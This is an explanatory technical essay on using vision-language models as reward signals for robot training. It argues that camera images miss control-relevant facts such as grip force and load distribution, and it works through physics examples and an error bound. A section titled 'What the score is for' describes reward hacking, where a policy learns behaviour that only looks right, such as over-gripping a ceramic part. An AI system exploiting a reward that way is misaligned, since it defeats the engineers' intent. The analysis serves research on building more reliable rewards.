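# The mismatch between visible semantics and control semantics in vision-language-model rewards

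## How a vision-language model is used as a reward

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text together, so that it can match a picture to a caption, describe a scene or answer questions about one. Robotics researchers also use VLMs to score how well a robot follows a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", based on camera images of the robot. The score serves as a reward when it is used to train the robot. VLMs recognise mugs and sinks well, but the robot's success often depends on things a camera records poorly, such as how hard the gripper presses on the mug.

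### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that chooses a robot's actions from what its sensors report. In reinforcement learning the robot tries out behaviour, each attempt earns a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the largest expected sum

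$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else in the formula refers to the task. An engineer may want an unbroken mug in the sink, but the algorithm works only on r_t, so the reward has to stand in for everything the engineer wants.

Computing a reward for a real robot is laborious. Rewards usually come from people who label attempts by hand or from formulas that engineers write and tune by trial and error (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). A formula for placing a bowl on a plate might combine the distance between the two with a check that the gripper has let go. A different task needs a new formula, and someone has to measure its inputs. For folding cloth, that means tracking many separate points on the fabric (Wang,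 Sun and colleagues, 2024, *RL-VLM-F*). A simulator provides these measurements automatically, but they are not readily available in a real kitchen. A VLM instead uses camera images and a sentence describing the task, which can be rewritten for a new task.

### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

The simplest method uses CLIP, a VLM from 2021 that consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training on pairs of images and captions turns matching arrows towards each other and mismatched arrows apart. The reward is then the cosine of the angle between the arrow for the camera image and the arrow for the instruction:

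$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s)) \rVert}$$

Here l is the sentence, s is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and ψ(s) is the camera image of that state. The state enters the formula only through ψ(s), so the reward cannot contain any information about the state that is missing from the image.

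In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues called this approach VLM-RM and used it to train a simulated humanoid. The program stores rendered frames as the simulator runs, and CLIP embeds them in batches. A standard learning algorithm then uses each frame's cosine similarity to a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", as the reward. After some changes to the scene and the camera, a human rater judged that the humanoid had learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and "arms crossed" in none. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish these two poses from ordinary standing. The third failure, standing on one leg, may have been impossible for a body with round feet. Of four CLIP models,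 only the largest produced a kneeling robot.

The plain cosine responds to everything in the picture, including things that have nothing to do with the task. VLM-RM therefore has an optional correction that uses a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot". Write g, b and e for the embeddings of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the image, all scaled to length one, and L for the line through b and g. The corrected reward is

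$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\, e + (1-\alpha)\,e - g \big\rVert^2$$

When α = 0, this reward is the original cosine similarity. When α = 1, it depends only on the image's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The correction removes irrelevant detail but adds no information that was missing from the image.

Cosine similarity tends to be too imprecise as a reward for manipulation tasks. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots it over an expert demonstration, where it should rise steadily as the task nears completion, but it only partly tracks the expert's progress.

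### Asking a generative model

A generative VLM writes text, so an engineer can simply ask it for an assessment. The most direct request is a grade. Wang and colleagues tried this as a point of comparison, with a prompt for a score between 0 and 1 where 1 means that the image shows the goal perfectly achieved. They regard such raw scores as noisy and inconsistent, and their own method, RL-VLM-F, asks for a comparison instead. It draws two images from the robot's recent experience and prompts the VLM to describe how well each meets the written goal. A second prompt turns that description into one of three labels: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no discernible difference. A separate, smaller network r then learns to give each image a reward that reproduces the choices, under the rule

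$$P(\text{image 1 preferred to image 0}) = \frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(0)} + e^{r(1)}}$$

The method discards pairs labeled "no discernible difference". Wang and colleagues also say that the method is for tasks whose success is discernible from an image or a sequence of images. Most later work makes this assumption without stating it.

A progress score measures how far the task has advanced, from 0 at the start to 1 when the goal is met. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, obtain one by giving an off-the-shelf VLM 30 frames of a video and asking for a completion percentage for each. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames. When the frames were in order, the VLM tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did, apparently because later frames usually do show more progress. Only the first frame stays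 in place, as an anchor, since many videos would look just as plausible backwards.

Commercial models now offer this kind of assessment as a feature. According to Google's documentation page *Video understanding*, Gemini Robotics ER 2 sorts a video into one of five completion brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The launch announcement, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, states that the model detects success and failure from raw video, instead of the static snapshots used before, to catch failures mid-task.

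None of these numbers has a guaranteed scale. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the output of a model that wasn't trained to give rewards as a "semantic prior", an informed guess from general knowledge, which engineers often have to rescale or threshold before they can use it.

### Reward models trained on robot data

The third route is to train a VLM specifically to score robots. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward in this way, in two sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters, from the open model Qwen3-VL. It takes the video of a whole attempt together with the instruction and returns a single grade for the final state:

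- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, with major requirements violated
- 4: one minor requirement missing
- 5: all requirements satisfied

They chose a graded scale after trials in simulation, where policies learned faster from learned progress rewards than from learned success-or-failure rewards. A five-step scale worked about as well as a continuous one, and people apply it more consistently.

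Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures for RoboReward's training set by altering successful recordings. They either replaced a video's instruction with one the robot had not fulfilled, or kept the instruction and cut the video short. They also added RoboArena, a collection of real policy trials, both good and bad, that human evaluators had scored. The training set contained about 45,000 scored episodes.

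Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, it returns a progress score and a success estimate for each frame. Given a second video, it also predicts which of the two better fulfils the instruction. Internally, it uses eight frames per video, always including the first and the current one. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, so frame t in an expert demonstration of T frames is labelled t/T complete. Failed attempts have no such label, so the model learns from them by comparison with successes. It also trains on videos that run partly backwards, for which the correct progress score falls.

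Some reward models use images from several cameras. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-Dopamine, which can take synchronised views of a "before" and an "after" state as input and returns a signed step between −1 and 1. Extra cameras help when one view hides what another shows, but they add only visual information, and no label in any of these training schemes comes from a force sensor.

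### Visible semantics and control semantics

Visible semantics means the objects, materials, places, poses and apparent events that a viewer can name from an image. Control semantics means the distinctions that change what an action will do or whether it succeeds, such as force, friction, support and load. Both phrases are descriptive labels, not established terms, and the literature uses several names for the same ideas.

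The closest match is in *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026), which discusses policies built on VLMs and separates semantic representations (what objects are, what an instruction means) from physical ones (mass, friction, contact geometry). It counts a capability as physical if, with the meaning of the scene held fixed, a change in the physical conditions calls for a different action. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Some simulators let a robot that drives into a wall slide along it, so an impossible movement looks like progress. The paper uses "physical executability gap" for the difference between what such an agent plans and what a physical robot could carry out. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the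 term "semantic-motor gap", and *Physical AI* (2026) warns against mistaking semantic plausibility for physical certainty.

Visible semantics and control semantics overlap. An image can show that a shelf is sagging under its load or that wet ice is slippery, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they write that static images cannot reveal physical properties at all. Their argument is sound for situations that look alike but behave differently.

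A small invented case makes this concrete. A gripper with two flat fingers holds a rigid ceramic part of half a kilogram, motionless in front of a camera. The instruction is "hold the part firmly without damaging it". With a friction coefficient of 0.5 at each finger, a grip of N newtons can carry a load of 2 × 0.5 × N = N newtons, and the part weighs about 4.9. The camera takes three photographs:

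- At 6 newtons the part stays put for now, but it will slip as soon as the arm accelerates upwards at more than about 2.2 metres per second squared.
- At 20 newtons the grip is sound.
- At 80 newtons the part is secure, but the force has started a crack inside it, because the ceramic tolerates only 50.

Neither the fingers nor the part deform visibly, so the three grips look the same in a photograph. The task state, meaning the physical facts that determine whether the instruction is fulfilled, differs for each grip, and only the 20-newton grip fulfils the instruction.

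| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Question about the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM, by Rocamonde and colleagues | One frame, one sentence | A cosine | Does this picture match the words? |
| RL-VLM-F, by Wang and colleagues | Two images, the goal | First, second or no discernible difference | Which grip looks better? |
| GVL, by Ma and colleagues | 30 frames, mostly shuffled, and the task | A percentage per frame | How complete does the task look in each frame? |
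| RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues | Video of the attempt, the instruction | A grade from 1 to 5 | Does the final state appear to meet every requirement? |
| Robometer, by Liang and colleagues | One or two videos, the instruction | Progress and success per frame; a preference for a pair | How far along is it, is it done, and which attempt is better? |

Each question in the last column has a reasonable answer, but that answer is the same for all three grips. In RL-VLM-F, the correct label for any pair is "no discernible difference", and since the method discards such pairs, the reward network never trains on an example that concerns force. The survey of reward models also describes models that estimate future outcomes, such as the expected remaining reward. For the gripper, such a model would predict whether the part will still be between the fingers at the end of the lift. That outcome depends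 on force, but a model given the same photograph is no better able to tell the grips apart. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability and may miss failures they cause until something becomes visible.

### What the score is for

Engineers use these scores in three main ways. They select the better recorded attempts as training examples for a policy that learns by imitation. They monitor a robot as it works and stop it, or call a person, when the score stalls or drops. They also train policies on the score by reinforcement learning. Robometer's developers tested it in all three roles.

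Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that filtering needs only a correct ordering of whole attempts, while monitoring needs to detect failures as they happen. In the gripper case, a filter would keep all three recordings, adding a few bad examples to a large collection. A monitor would not flag the 6-newton grip until the part began to slide. Both errors do harm, but the robot does not change its behaviour to raise the score in either case.

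In training, the algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, and where appearance and task state disagree, it can settle on behaviour that only looks right. Behaviour that raises the reward without doing the intended task is usually called reward hacking. A flaw that affects one recording in a thousand is a minor problem when the model is used to filter recordings, but a policy in training may find that one case and repeat it. Rocamonde and colleagues are optimistic about larger models, but they call independent monitoring of robots trained in this way "crucial".

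Suppose the robot with the ceramic part now learns from video that also covers the lift. At 6 newtons it drops the part, which any of these models should be able to recognise, so the attempt earns a low reward. At 80 newtons the part still looks whole at the end. Training would push the grip force up from 6 newtons, and nothing visible in the video would keep it from going past 50.

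## What a single image leaves undetermined

The three grips on the ceramic part look the same in a photograph, so any score computed from the photograph is wrong about at least one of them. Elementary probability gives the size of this unavoidable error.

### The lowest error a score can have

Let o be the image, r the true reward (the one the physical state deserves) and f(o) the score. Many states can share one image, so for a given o the true reward has a mean, m(o) = E[r | o], and a variance, Var(r | o). The error of the score splits into two parts:

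$$f(o) - r = \big(f(o) - m(o)\big) + \big(m(o) - r\big)$$

Now square both sides and average over all the states that give the image o. The first bracket is the same for every one of them and the second averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. Averaging again, this time over images, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(o)-r)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(o)-m(o))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid o)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid o)\big]$$

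The derivation doesn't depend on what f is. It could be a cosine, a grade from 1 to 5, or the output of a network of any size, trained on any amount of data. Random variation in its output only adds to the error.

For the gripper, suppose that 30% of the occasions behind this photograph are 6-newton grips, 50% are 20-newton grips and 20% are 80-newton grips. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The mean is then 0.5, and the variance is

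$$0.3\,(0-0.5)^2 + 0.5\,(1-0.5)^2 + 0.2\,(0-0.5)^2 = 0.25$$

The best available score is 0.5 for all three grips, which is always off by half the scale. Always scoring 1, or always scoring 0, would give a higher mean squared error, 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The score's absolute values are poor, and it can't rank the attempts correctly either, because the three grips tie. The AUROC, the chance that a random sound grip scores above a random unsound one (with ties counting half), is 0.5, the same as guessing. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version of this problem in a reward model that they trained only on rankings. When two states differed in true reward by between 0.06 and 0.7 of the full range, the model ordered them correctly more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which should be the easiest to order. Krack and colleagues attribute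 this to their data collection, in which the robot switched to random movements once it had solved a task, so states with very different rewards could look similar. For instance, the model could not identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper.

The floor also depends on how common each state is. If the controller applies 20 newtons 96% of the time and each of the other forces 2% of the time, the variance drops to 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.04. A constant score of 0.96 would then have a low average error, even though it would also give every cracked part 0.96 and its AUROC would still be 0.5.

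Many hidden differences are harmless. Grips of 15 and 25 newtons also look alike, but both are sound. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the term "irreducible regret" for the extra loss from choosing an action based on an observation instead of the full state. If one observation fits two states that require opposite actions, this regret is min{p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂}, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the states and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses from acting wrongly in each. Suppose the robot learns only that its grip on the ceramic part is wrong, and has to tighten or loosen it. With the original frequencies, the grip is too weak with probability 0.6 and too strong with probability 0.4. If either mistake gives a loss of 1, the best rule is always to tighten, and the average loss is 0.4.

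Real images are rarely pixel-identical, but near-identical ones cause much the same problem. *IntentVLA* (2026) introduces AliasBench, a benchmark of manipulation tasks designed so that nearly identical views require different next actions. For each ambiguous frame, *IntentVLA* reports the five nearest neighbours in the features of Qwen3-VL-8B, which belongs to the model family behind RoboReward. Of those neighbours, 49.7% came from moments with a different intended action, and the figure for PaliGemma 2 was 51.3%. Because the tasks are ambiguous by design, these figures don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary tasks.

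### Missing information and unused information

The variance term in the error equation comes from information missing from the image. The other term, the squared distance between f(o) and m(o), comes from information that the image contains but the model fails to use. A model that scored the gripper photograph at 0.8 would have an error of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. Better training could remove the 0.09, but the 0.25 would remain as long as the model had only that photograph.

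Both problems appear in *SABER* (Palanivelu, Sze and colleagues, 2026), which aims to keep a four-legged robot from stepping on certain things, such as pipes and fragile boxes. A controller that receives only the shape of the ground cannot tell a permitted stepping stone from a forbidden one of the same shape, and Palanivelu and colleagues point out that no reward shaping or extra training can recover the difference. They therefore added a channel to the robot's map that marks forbidden cells. This supplied the missing information, but the network did not automatically use it well. When they kept the channel but removed only a component that feeds the marks directly into the network's attention, contacts with forbidden ground rose by 55%, though the robot followed its speed commands as well as before.

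Nobody knows m(o) for real kitchens, so separating the two terms takes experiments. If any method can estimate a quantity from the images better than the reward model does, the images contain information that the model didn't use. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a video encoder on force labels improved its force estimates, so the encoder had left some information unused. Failure is much weaker evidence that information is missing, because a dozen models with similar training may all fail to estimate force from an image that contains useful cues. Proving that information is missing requires two states that produce the same image but deserve different rewards, and elementary mechanics provides many examples.

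### Grip force

An object's motion does carry information about the forces on it. For a rigid object of mass m and acceleration a, the contact forces F_k have to satisfy

$$\sum_k F_k = m(a - g), \qquad \sum_k (p_k - c) \times F_k = \tau$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, p_k the point where force k acts, c the centre of mass and τ the torque that the object's rotation requires. Motion therefore fixes only two sums. Two fingers that press on opposite sides with N newtons each contribute +N and −N along the same line, which adds nothing to either sum, whatever N is.

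Friction sets a lower limit on grip force, which is 4.9 newtons per finger for the ceramic part at rest. If a video shows the part accelerating upwards at *a* m/s² without slipping, the minimum rises to 0.5 × (9.81 + *a*) newtons. At *a* = 5 that is 7.4 newtons, which rules out the 6-newton grip. No lift, however fast, rules out the 80-newton grip, because a stronger grip can produce any motion that a weaker one can. Calculating the lower limit also requires the part's mass and friction coefficient, which a camera does not measure.

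*Towards Force Sensing from Vision* (Pham, Kheddar and colleagues, 2015) describes a method built on these equations. A single colour-and-depth camera tracks a hand and an object of known shape, mass and friction. The program calculates where the fingers touch the object and how the object accelerates, then finds the finger forces that explain the motion within the friction limits and have the smallest sum of squares. For the ceramic part, it would return 4.9 newtons per finger for all three grips. On a box fitted with force sensors, the computed forces added up to the right total, but people holding the box pressed harder with each finger than the program estimated. People generally grip more firmly than they need to, and the excess forces cancel each other out.

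To estimate the excess, Pham and colleagues recorded 160 manipulations by six people and trained two small neural networks on the sensor readings. One network predicts the overall strength of the excess grip, and the other predicts how the fingers share it. The estimates were off by about 10% on average and remained accurate for people outside the training data. This method works for human hands because people tend to grip in similar ways, which the networks can learn. It doesn't work for a robot gripper, whose controller sets how hard it presses.

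The same gap remains in recent work. *TactoHand* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates force labels for training videos from the motion of the objects, without a force sensor. It sets the mass of every rigid object to 1 kilogram, so the total force for our half-kilogram part would be twice the true value. It then distributes that total over the hand, favouring small, smoothly changing forces close to the object's surface. A network trained on these labels learns forces that are consistent with the motion, but the labels don't record how hard anyone squeezed. *HOForce* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the actual mass, shape and friction, and its estimates come within about 1 newton of fingertip sensor readings on average. The paper still describes its result as "one physically feasible distribution", since two opposing fingertips could squeeze harder with the same net effect.

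A door's resistance is another unknown. Tristram and colleagues note that a fridge and a cabinet can swing open along similar paths but need different pulls, because of friction or other resistance that is hard to see. Even the total force of the hand on the handle is therefore uncertain, since the motion reflects only the force left after resistance.

### How supports share a load

A rigid square table weighing 400 newtons stands on four feet, with its centre of mass in the middle. Number the feet 1 to 4 around the edge and write P₁ to P₄ for the upward forces on them. The table stays at rest if the forces add up to its weight and it doesn't tip about either of its two horizontal axes:

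$$P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4 = 400, \qquad P_1+P_2 = P_3+P_4, \qquad P_2+P_3 = P_1+P_4$$

These are three equations for four unknowns. One solution is 100 newtons on each foot. Another is 150 on feet 1 and 3, which are diagonally opposite, and 50 on feet 2 and 4. Each pair of neighbouring feet still carries 200, so the table balances just as well. In general, any t between −100 and 100 gives a solution:

$$(P_1, P_2, P_3, P_4) = (100+t,\; 100-t,\; 100+t,\; 100-t)$$

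At t = 100 the table balances on two feet while the other two touch the floor without bearing weight. Engineers call the problem of finding the force on each foot statically indeterminate. Engineering Statics' *Stability and Determinacy* explains that the equilibrium equations cannot determine all the support forces when the unknown forces outnumber the equations.

Leonhard Euler worked on this problem in the 1770s and got around it by imagining soft ground, into which each foot sinks in proportion to its load. Purdue University's *Example 6.9* (2018), a worked problem for engineering students, does the same for a car on four tyres. It treats each tyre as a spring of stiffness k and the body as rigid, which yields a fourth equation:

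$$\frac{P_1}{k_1} + \frac{P_3}{k_3} = \frac{P_2}{k_2} + \frac{P_4}{k_4}$$

With four equal springs, the table puts 100 newtons on each foot. If feet 1 and 3 are three times as stiff as the others, they carry 150 newtons each and the others carry 50. Small manufacturing errors have a similar effect. If all four feet compress by 1 millimetre per 200 newtons, a leg that is 1 millimetre too long adds 50 newtons to each foot on its diagonal and removes 50 from each of the other two. In an image 256 pixels wide that shows one metre of floor, a pixel covers about 4 millimetres, so the extra length would be practically invisible.

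The pattern +t, −t, +t, −t for the table, like squeezing for the gripper, is a set of forces that cancel and leave the motion unchanged. *Passive Reaction Analysis for Grasp Stability* (2018) makes this parallel explicit in robotics. The contact forces in a grasp of rigid bodies are statically indeterminate, and earlier studies resolved them, as Euler did, by modeling how the parts deform under load.

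Contact between objects can also mislead, because a method can get the finger forces nearly right and still be wrong about what else holds the object. Wang, Du and colleagues took 21 recordings of a person inserting a rod into a hole and calculated the finger forces twice, once with the simulated rod able to rest against the base and once without. The average error at the fingertips was 1.02 newtons both times. When they replayed the forces in a full simulation, 20 of the 21 insertions succeeded with the forces calculated with base contact, and none succeeded with the forces calculated without it.

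A closed crate hides something more basic. Take a crate 1 metre long that rests on a support at each end. The shell weighs 10 kilograms, evenly distributed, and a 30-kilogram block is fixed inside, x metres from the left end. Two supports and two equations leave nothing indeterminate once x is known. The left support carries half of the shell and a share of the block that shrinks as the block moves away:

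$$5 + 30\,(1 - x) \text{ kilograms}$$

This comes to 29 kilograms with the block at 0.2 metres and 11 kilograms with the block at 0.8 metres. The crate looks the same from outside in both cases. If the two positions are equally likely, the best estimate from a photograph is 20 kilograms, which is wrong by 9 kilograms either way.

A robot arm that can lift 20 kilograms can safely pick up the left end in one case but would be overloaded in the other. If a robot lifts the crate by the middle, the crate tips to the left or to the right with a torque of about 88 newton-metres, because its centre of mass is 0.225 metres to that side of the midpoint.

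### Ground and robot

Traversability depends on the robot as well as the ground. If a board across a ditch breaks under more than 40 kilograms, a 15-kilogram robot can cross it but a 60-kilogram robot cannot. With forward-facing cameras at the same height, the two robots can record identical pictures. A score computed from the picture and the sentence "cross the ditch" must then be the same for both, although the right answer is "yes" for the lighter robot and "no" for the heavier one. If the two robots use the model equally often, the lowest possible mean squared error is again 0.25.

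This gap is unusually easy to fill, because the engineer knows which robot will do the task and can add its weight, leg length or wheel size to the instruction, though the model may not use that information. The strength of the board is harder to establish, since a board that looks sound can be rotten inside.

Walking robots that sense only the shape of the ground have this problem with whole classes of terrain. Palanivelu and colleagues cite an earlier controller whose height map showed deep snow, soft vegetation and foam blocks as solid surfaces. The controller corrected its estimate only after a foot had sunk in. A colour camera does better because snow and grass are recognisable, and Palanivelu and colleagues use image recognition to mark surfaces their robot should avoid. A label such as "snow" narrows down how the ground might behave under a foot, but the same white surface can lie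 over packed ice or half a metre of powder.

### How far visible cues narrow the possibilities

All of these examples assume that the images are the same, which is open to challenge. Real fingers and objects deform, skin changes colour under pressure, and materials have a characteristic look. The bound survives this objection, but its value changes. If z is any extra cue, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid o, z)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid o)\big]$$

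so a new cue can lower the minimum error and never raises it. How much it helps is a question about particular cameras and objects.

If the gripper has soft pads that compress by 0.02 millimetres per newton, the three grips compress each pad by 0.12, 0.4 and 1.6 millimetres. A close-up camera at 0.1 millimetres per pixel would show shifts of about 1, 4 and 16 pixels, enough to tell the grips apart. In a wide shot at 4 millimetres per pixel, even the strongest grip moves the edge by less than half a pixel. So whether grip force is missing from the image can depend on the camera's position.

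Several research groups have used such cues to estimate force. *Force/Torque Sensing for Soft Grippers using an External Camera* (2022) estimates force and torque from how a soft gripper bends, and cites earlier work that estimated forces on soft tissue during surgery. The review *Trading Sensing for Structure* (2026) lists fingernail colour, deformation and skin displacement as cues to how hard a fingertip presses. According to the review, accuracy depends heavily on high-resolution images and suffers from poor lighting and obstructed views. External-image methods can also struggle with objects that don't move. The stationary ceramic part, held between hard fingers and viewed by an ordinary workspace camera, is close to the worst case. Single-image estimates have also mostly been limited to hands pressing on flat surfaces, and *EgoPHI* (2026) claims to be the first to extend them to rigid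 and jointed objects.

People routinely use vision to judge how much force to apply. Tristram and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged an object's likely weight from its appearance and set their initial lifting force accordingly. When the expectation was wrong, seeing the object during the lift helped them correct it. A reward model could learn similar expectations, for instance that a steel pan is heavy or that an eggshell breaks easily. These expectations improve estimates on average, but they can't distinguish a full opaque carton from an empty one before anyone lifts it, and a reward for careful handling may depend on that difference.

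### What video, a second camera and a force sensor add

Video helps when the hidden fact affects something that moves. For the ceramic part, a clip of a brisk lift reveals the 6-newton grip, because the part slips. When the part doesn't slip, the grip is 20 newtons in five sevenths of cases and 80 newtons in two sevenths. The variance in those cases is 10/49, or about 0.20. A slip leaves no uncertainty, so the overall minimum falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. More footage of the same lift would not reduce it further unless the crack became visible.

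A second camera helps when the evidence is visible from another position. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that, from the front, a cube resting on another cube can look much like one standing behind it. They note that a complementary camera can recover what an obstacle hides, while knowing a camera's exact position only helps to interpret its view. Their robot experiments support combining views. For rigid fingers or a closed crate, adding outside cameras doesn't change the minimum, no matter how many are used.

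The information a force sensor adds depends on where it is mounted. Many robots have one at the wrist, between the arm and the gripper. According to the survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), such a sensor measures only the resultant force and torque, which are generally not enough to determine where a tool makes contact. It can also miss contacts elsewhere on the arm. When two fingers squeeze an object, their opposing forces cancel before they reach the wrist, so this sensor cannot distinguish the three grips any better than the photograph can. *PinFT* (2026), which describes a miniature sensor for tweezers, concludes that each tip needs its own sensor.

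| Hidden fact | Video | Second camera | Force sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip force on a rigid part | Exposes weak grips that slip, but sets no upper limit | No help | Fingertip sensors measure it; a wrist sensor does not |
| Load on each of four feet | No help while the table stands still | No help unless the feet visibly compress | A scale under one foot gives all four loads |
| Position of a block in a closed crate | Shows which way the crate tips when lifted | No help from outside | A scale under one support distinguishes the two positions |
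| Strength of the ground | Shows sinking or breaking once something steps on it | May show a gap or crack underneath | Measures the load on a foot, not the load the ground could bear |
| Cube on or behind another cube | Helps if a cube or the camera moves | Usually settles it | Little help after the gripper lets go |

The scale under one foot is enough because the three balance equations determine the rest, so a reading of 150 newtons means that t is 50. This requires knowing the table's weight and centre of mass. The two scales in the crate's place would be needed if its total mass were unknown.

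Knowing the force is also not enough to predict its effect. A grip that reads 80 newtons at the fingertip is too strong only because the ceramic part can withstand at most 50. That limit is a property of the material, and neither the camera nor the force sensor measures it before the part begins to crack.

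## Why training favours object recognition and visual shortcuts

Close-up footage of a gripper's soft finger pads shows how hard it is pressing, but a reward model may still give a weak grip and a secure one the same score. In this case, the image contains the information but the model doesn't use it, so better training can reduce the error.

### Three ways to miss a visible cue

In a generative VLM, an image encoder turns the picture into features, which are long lists of numbers, and a language model then turns those features and a question into an answer. CLIP uses the cosine in place of the language model. A cue such as the bulge of a pad can be lost at either stage, or the model may rely on something else that usually accompanies the cue. A link that holds in the training data but does not cause success is a spurious correlation, and relying on one is called shortcut learning.

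Two of the three tests need a probe, a small readout that researchers train to extract one fact from the features while the model stays fixed.

| Failure | Test | Telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded cue: the encoder's features don't contain it | Train a probe to read the cue from the features | The probe does no better than guessing |
| Ignored cue: the features contain it, but the output doesn't depend on it | Compare the probe with the model's answers to the same images | The probe is right where the answer is wrong |
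| Stand-in: the output follows something that usually accompanies the cue | Change the stand-in alone | The score moves although the correct score does not |

A probe's failure to detect a cue is only weak evidence that the features lack it, since they may hold the cue in a form too complicated for a small readout. Success can also be misleading if the probe has learned something that correlates with the cue instead of the cue itself.

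*CriticHack* (2026) reports a stand-in test of Robometer. After a simulated robot finished, the program returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting place and rendered the images again. The average score for attempts on the wrong object fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes barely changed.

### What contrastive training separates

CLIP's training method, contrastive learning, is a matching exercise. Each batch holds N images and their N captions, with embeddings u₁ to u_N and v₁ to v_N, all of length one. The loss is

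$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The positive number τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

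The other captions in the batch determine what the encoder has to learn. Given a photograph of a robot gripping a cup, it can rule out "a dog on a beach" just by recognising a robot, but to rule out "a robot gripping a plate" it has to tell a cup from a plate. Suppose that two photographs in the batch have the caption "a robot gripping a cup", one taken at a grip force of 5 newtons and the other at 20, and that the difference is visible in the pads. Identical captions have identical embeddings, so each photograph matches both copies of the caption equally well. The first fraction therefore cannot exceed one half for either photograph, whatever the encoder extracts about the pads.

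The second fraction favours equal scores. If the model matches the caption to the 5-newton photograph with probability p and to the 20-newton one with probability 1 − p, the two loss terms add up to −ln p − ln(1 − p). That sum is 1.39 at p = 0.5 and 2.41 at p = 0.9, so training pushes both photographs towards the same similarity with the caption. Captions that gave the force would train the model to score the photographs differently, but photographers rarely know the force and even more rarely write it down.

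Captions also omit things as simple as where one object is relative to another. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, attribute this to reporting bias, the habit of leaving out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. They searched LAION, the two billion captioned images used to train the open CLIP models, for words about spatial relations and checked samples by hand. By their estimate, only 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". The open CLIP models scored 26% to 31% when choosing whether one object was on, under, left of or right of another, where guessing would score 25%. Larger models did no better than the smallest one, and more training data didn't help. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) likewise attributes CLIP's bias towards simple descriptions of salient objects to the short captions it was trained on.

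Better captions can remove some of these blind spots. Qwen2-VL, a generative model with undisclosed training data, scored 98% on the same spatial test. Kamath and colleagues also asked people to caption 100 photographs. With the instructions from COCO, a standard captioned dataset, 2 captions mentioned what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for this information, 44 did. This remedy works for things the annotator can see or infer, but an annotator would have to guess the grip force, so captions about force need a sensor reading.

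A cue that captions never mention may still remain in the image embedding, because the loss only constrains how that embedding compares with text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives an example using simple rendered scenes of two coloured shapes, each paired with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A linear probe on the same image embeddings predicted the colour of a given shape with 96% accuracy, against 12% for guessing, even though the test scenes used combinations of colour and shape that were absent from the probe's training data.

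The kind of score that VLM-RM uses as a reward ignores which colour belongs to which object. A robot that puts a red cup on a blue plate might earn nearly as much reward as one that puts a blue cup on a red plate, even though the image embedding distinguishes the two. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by applying a single linear map to the text embeddings. They trained the map on captions with swapped attributes and left both encoders unchanged.

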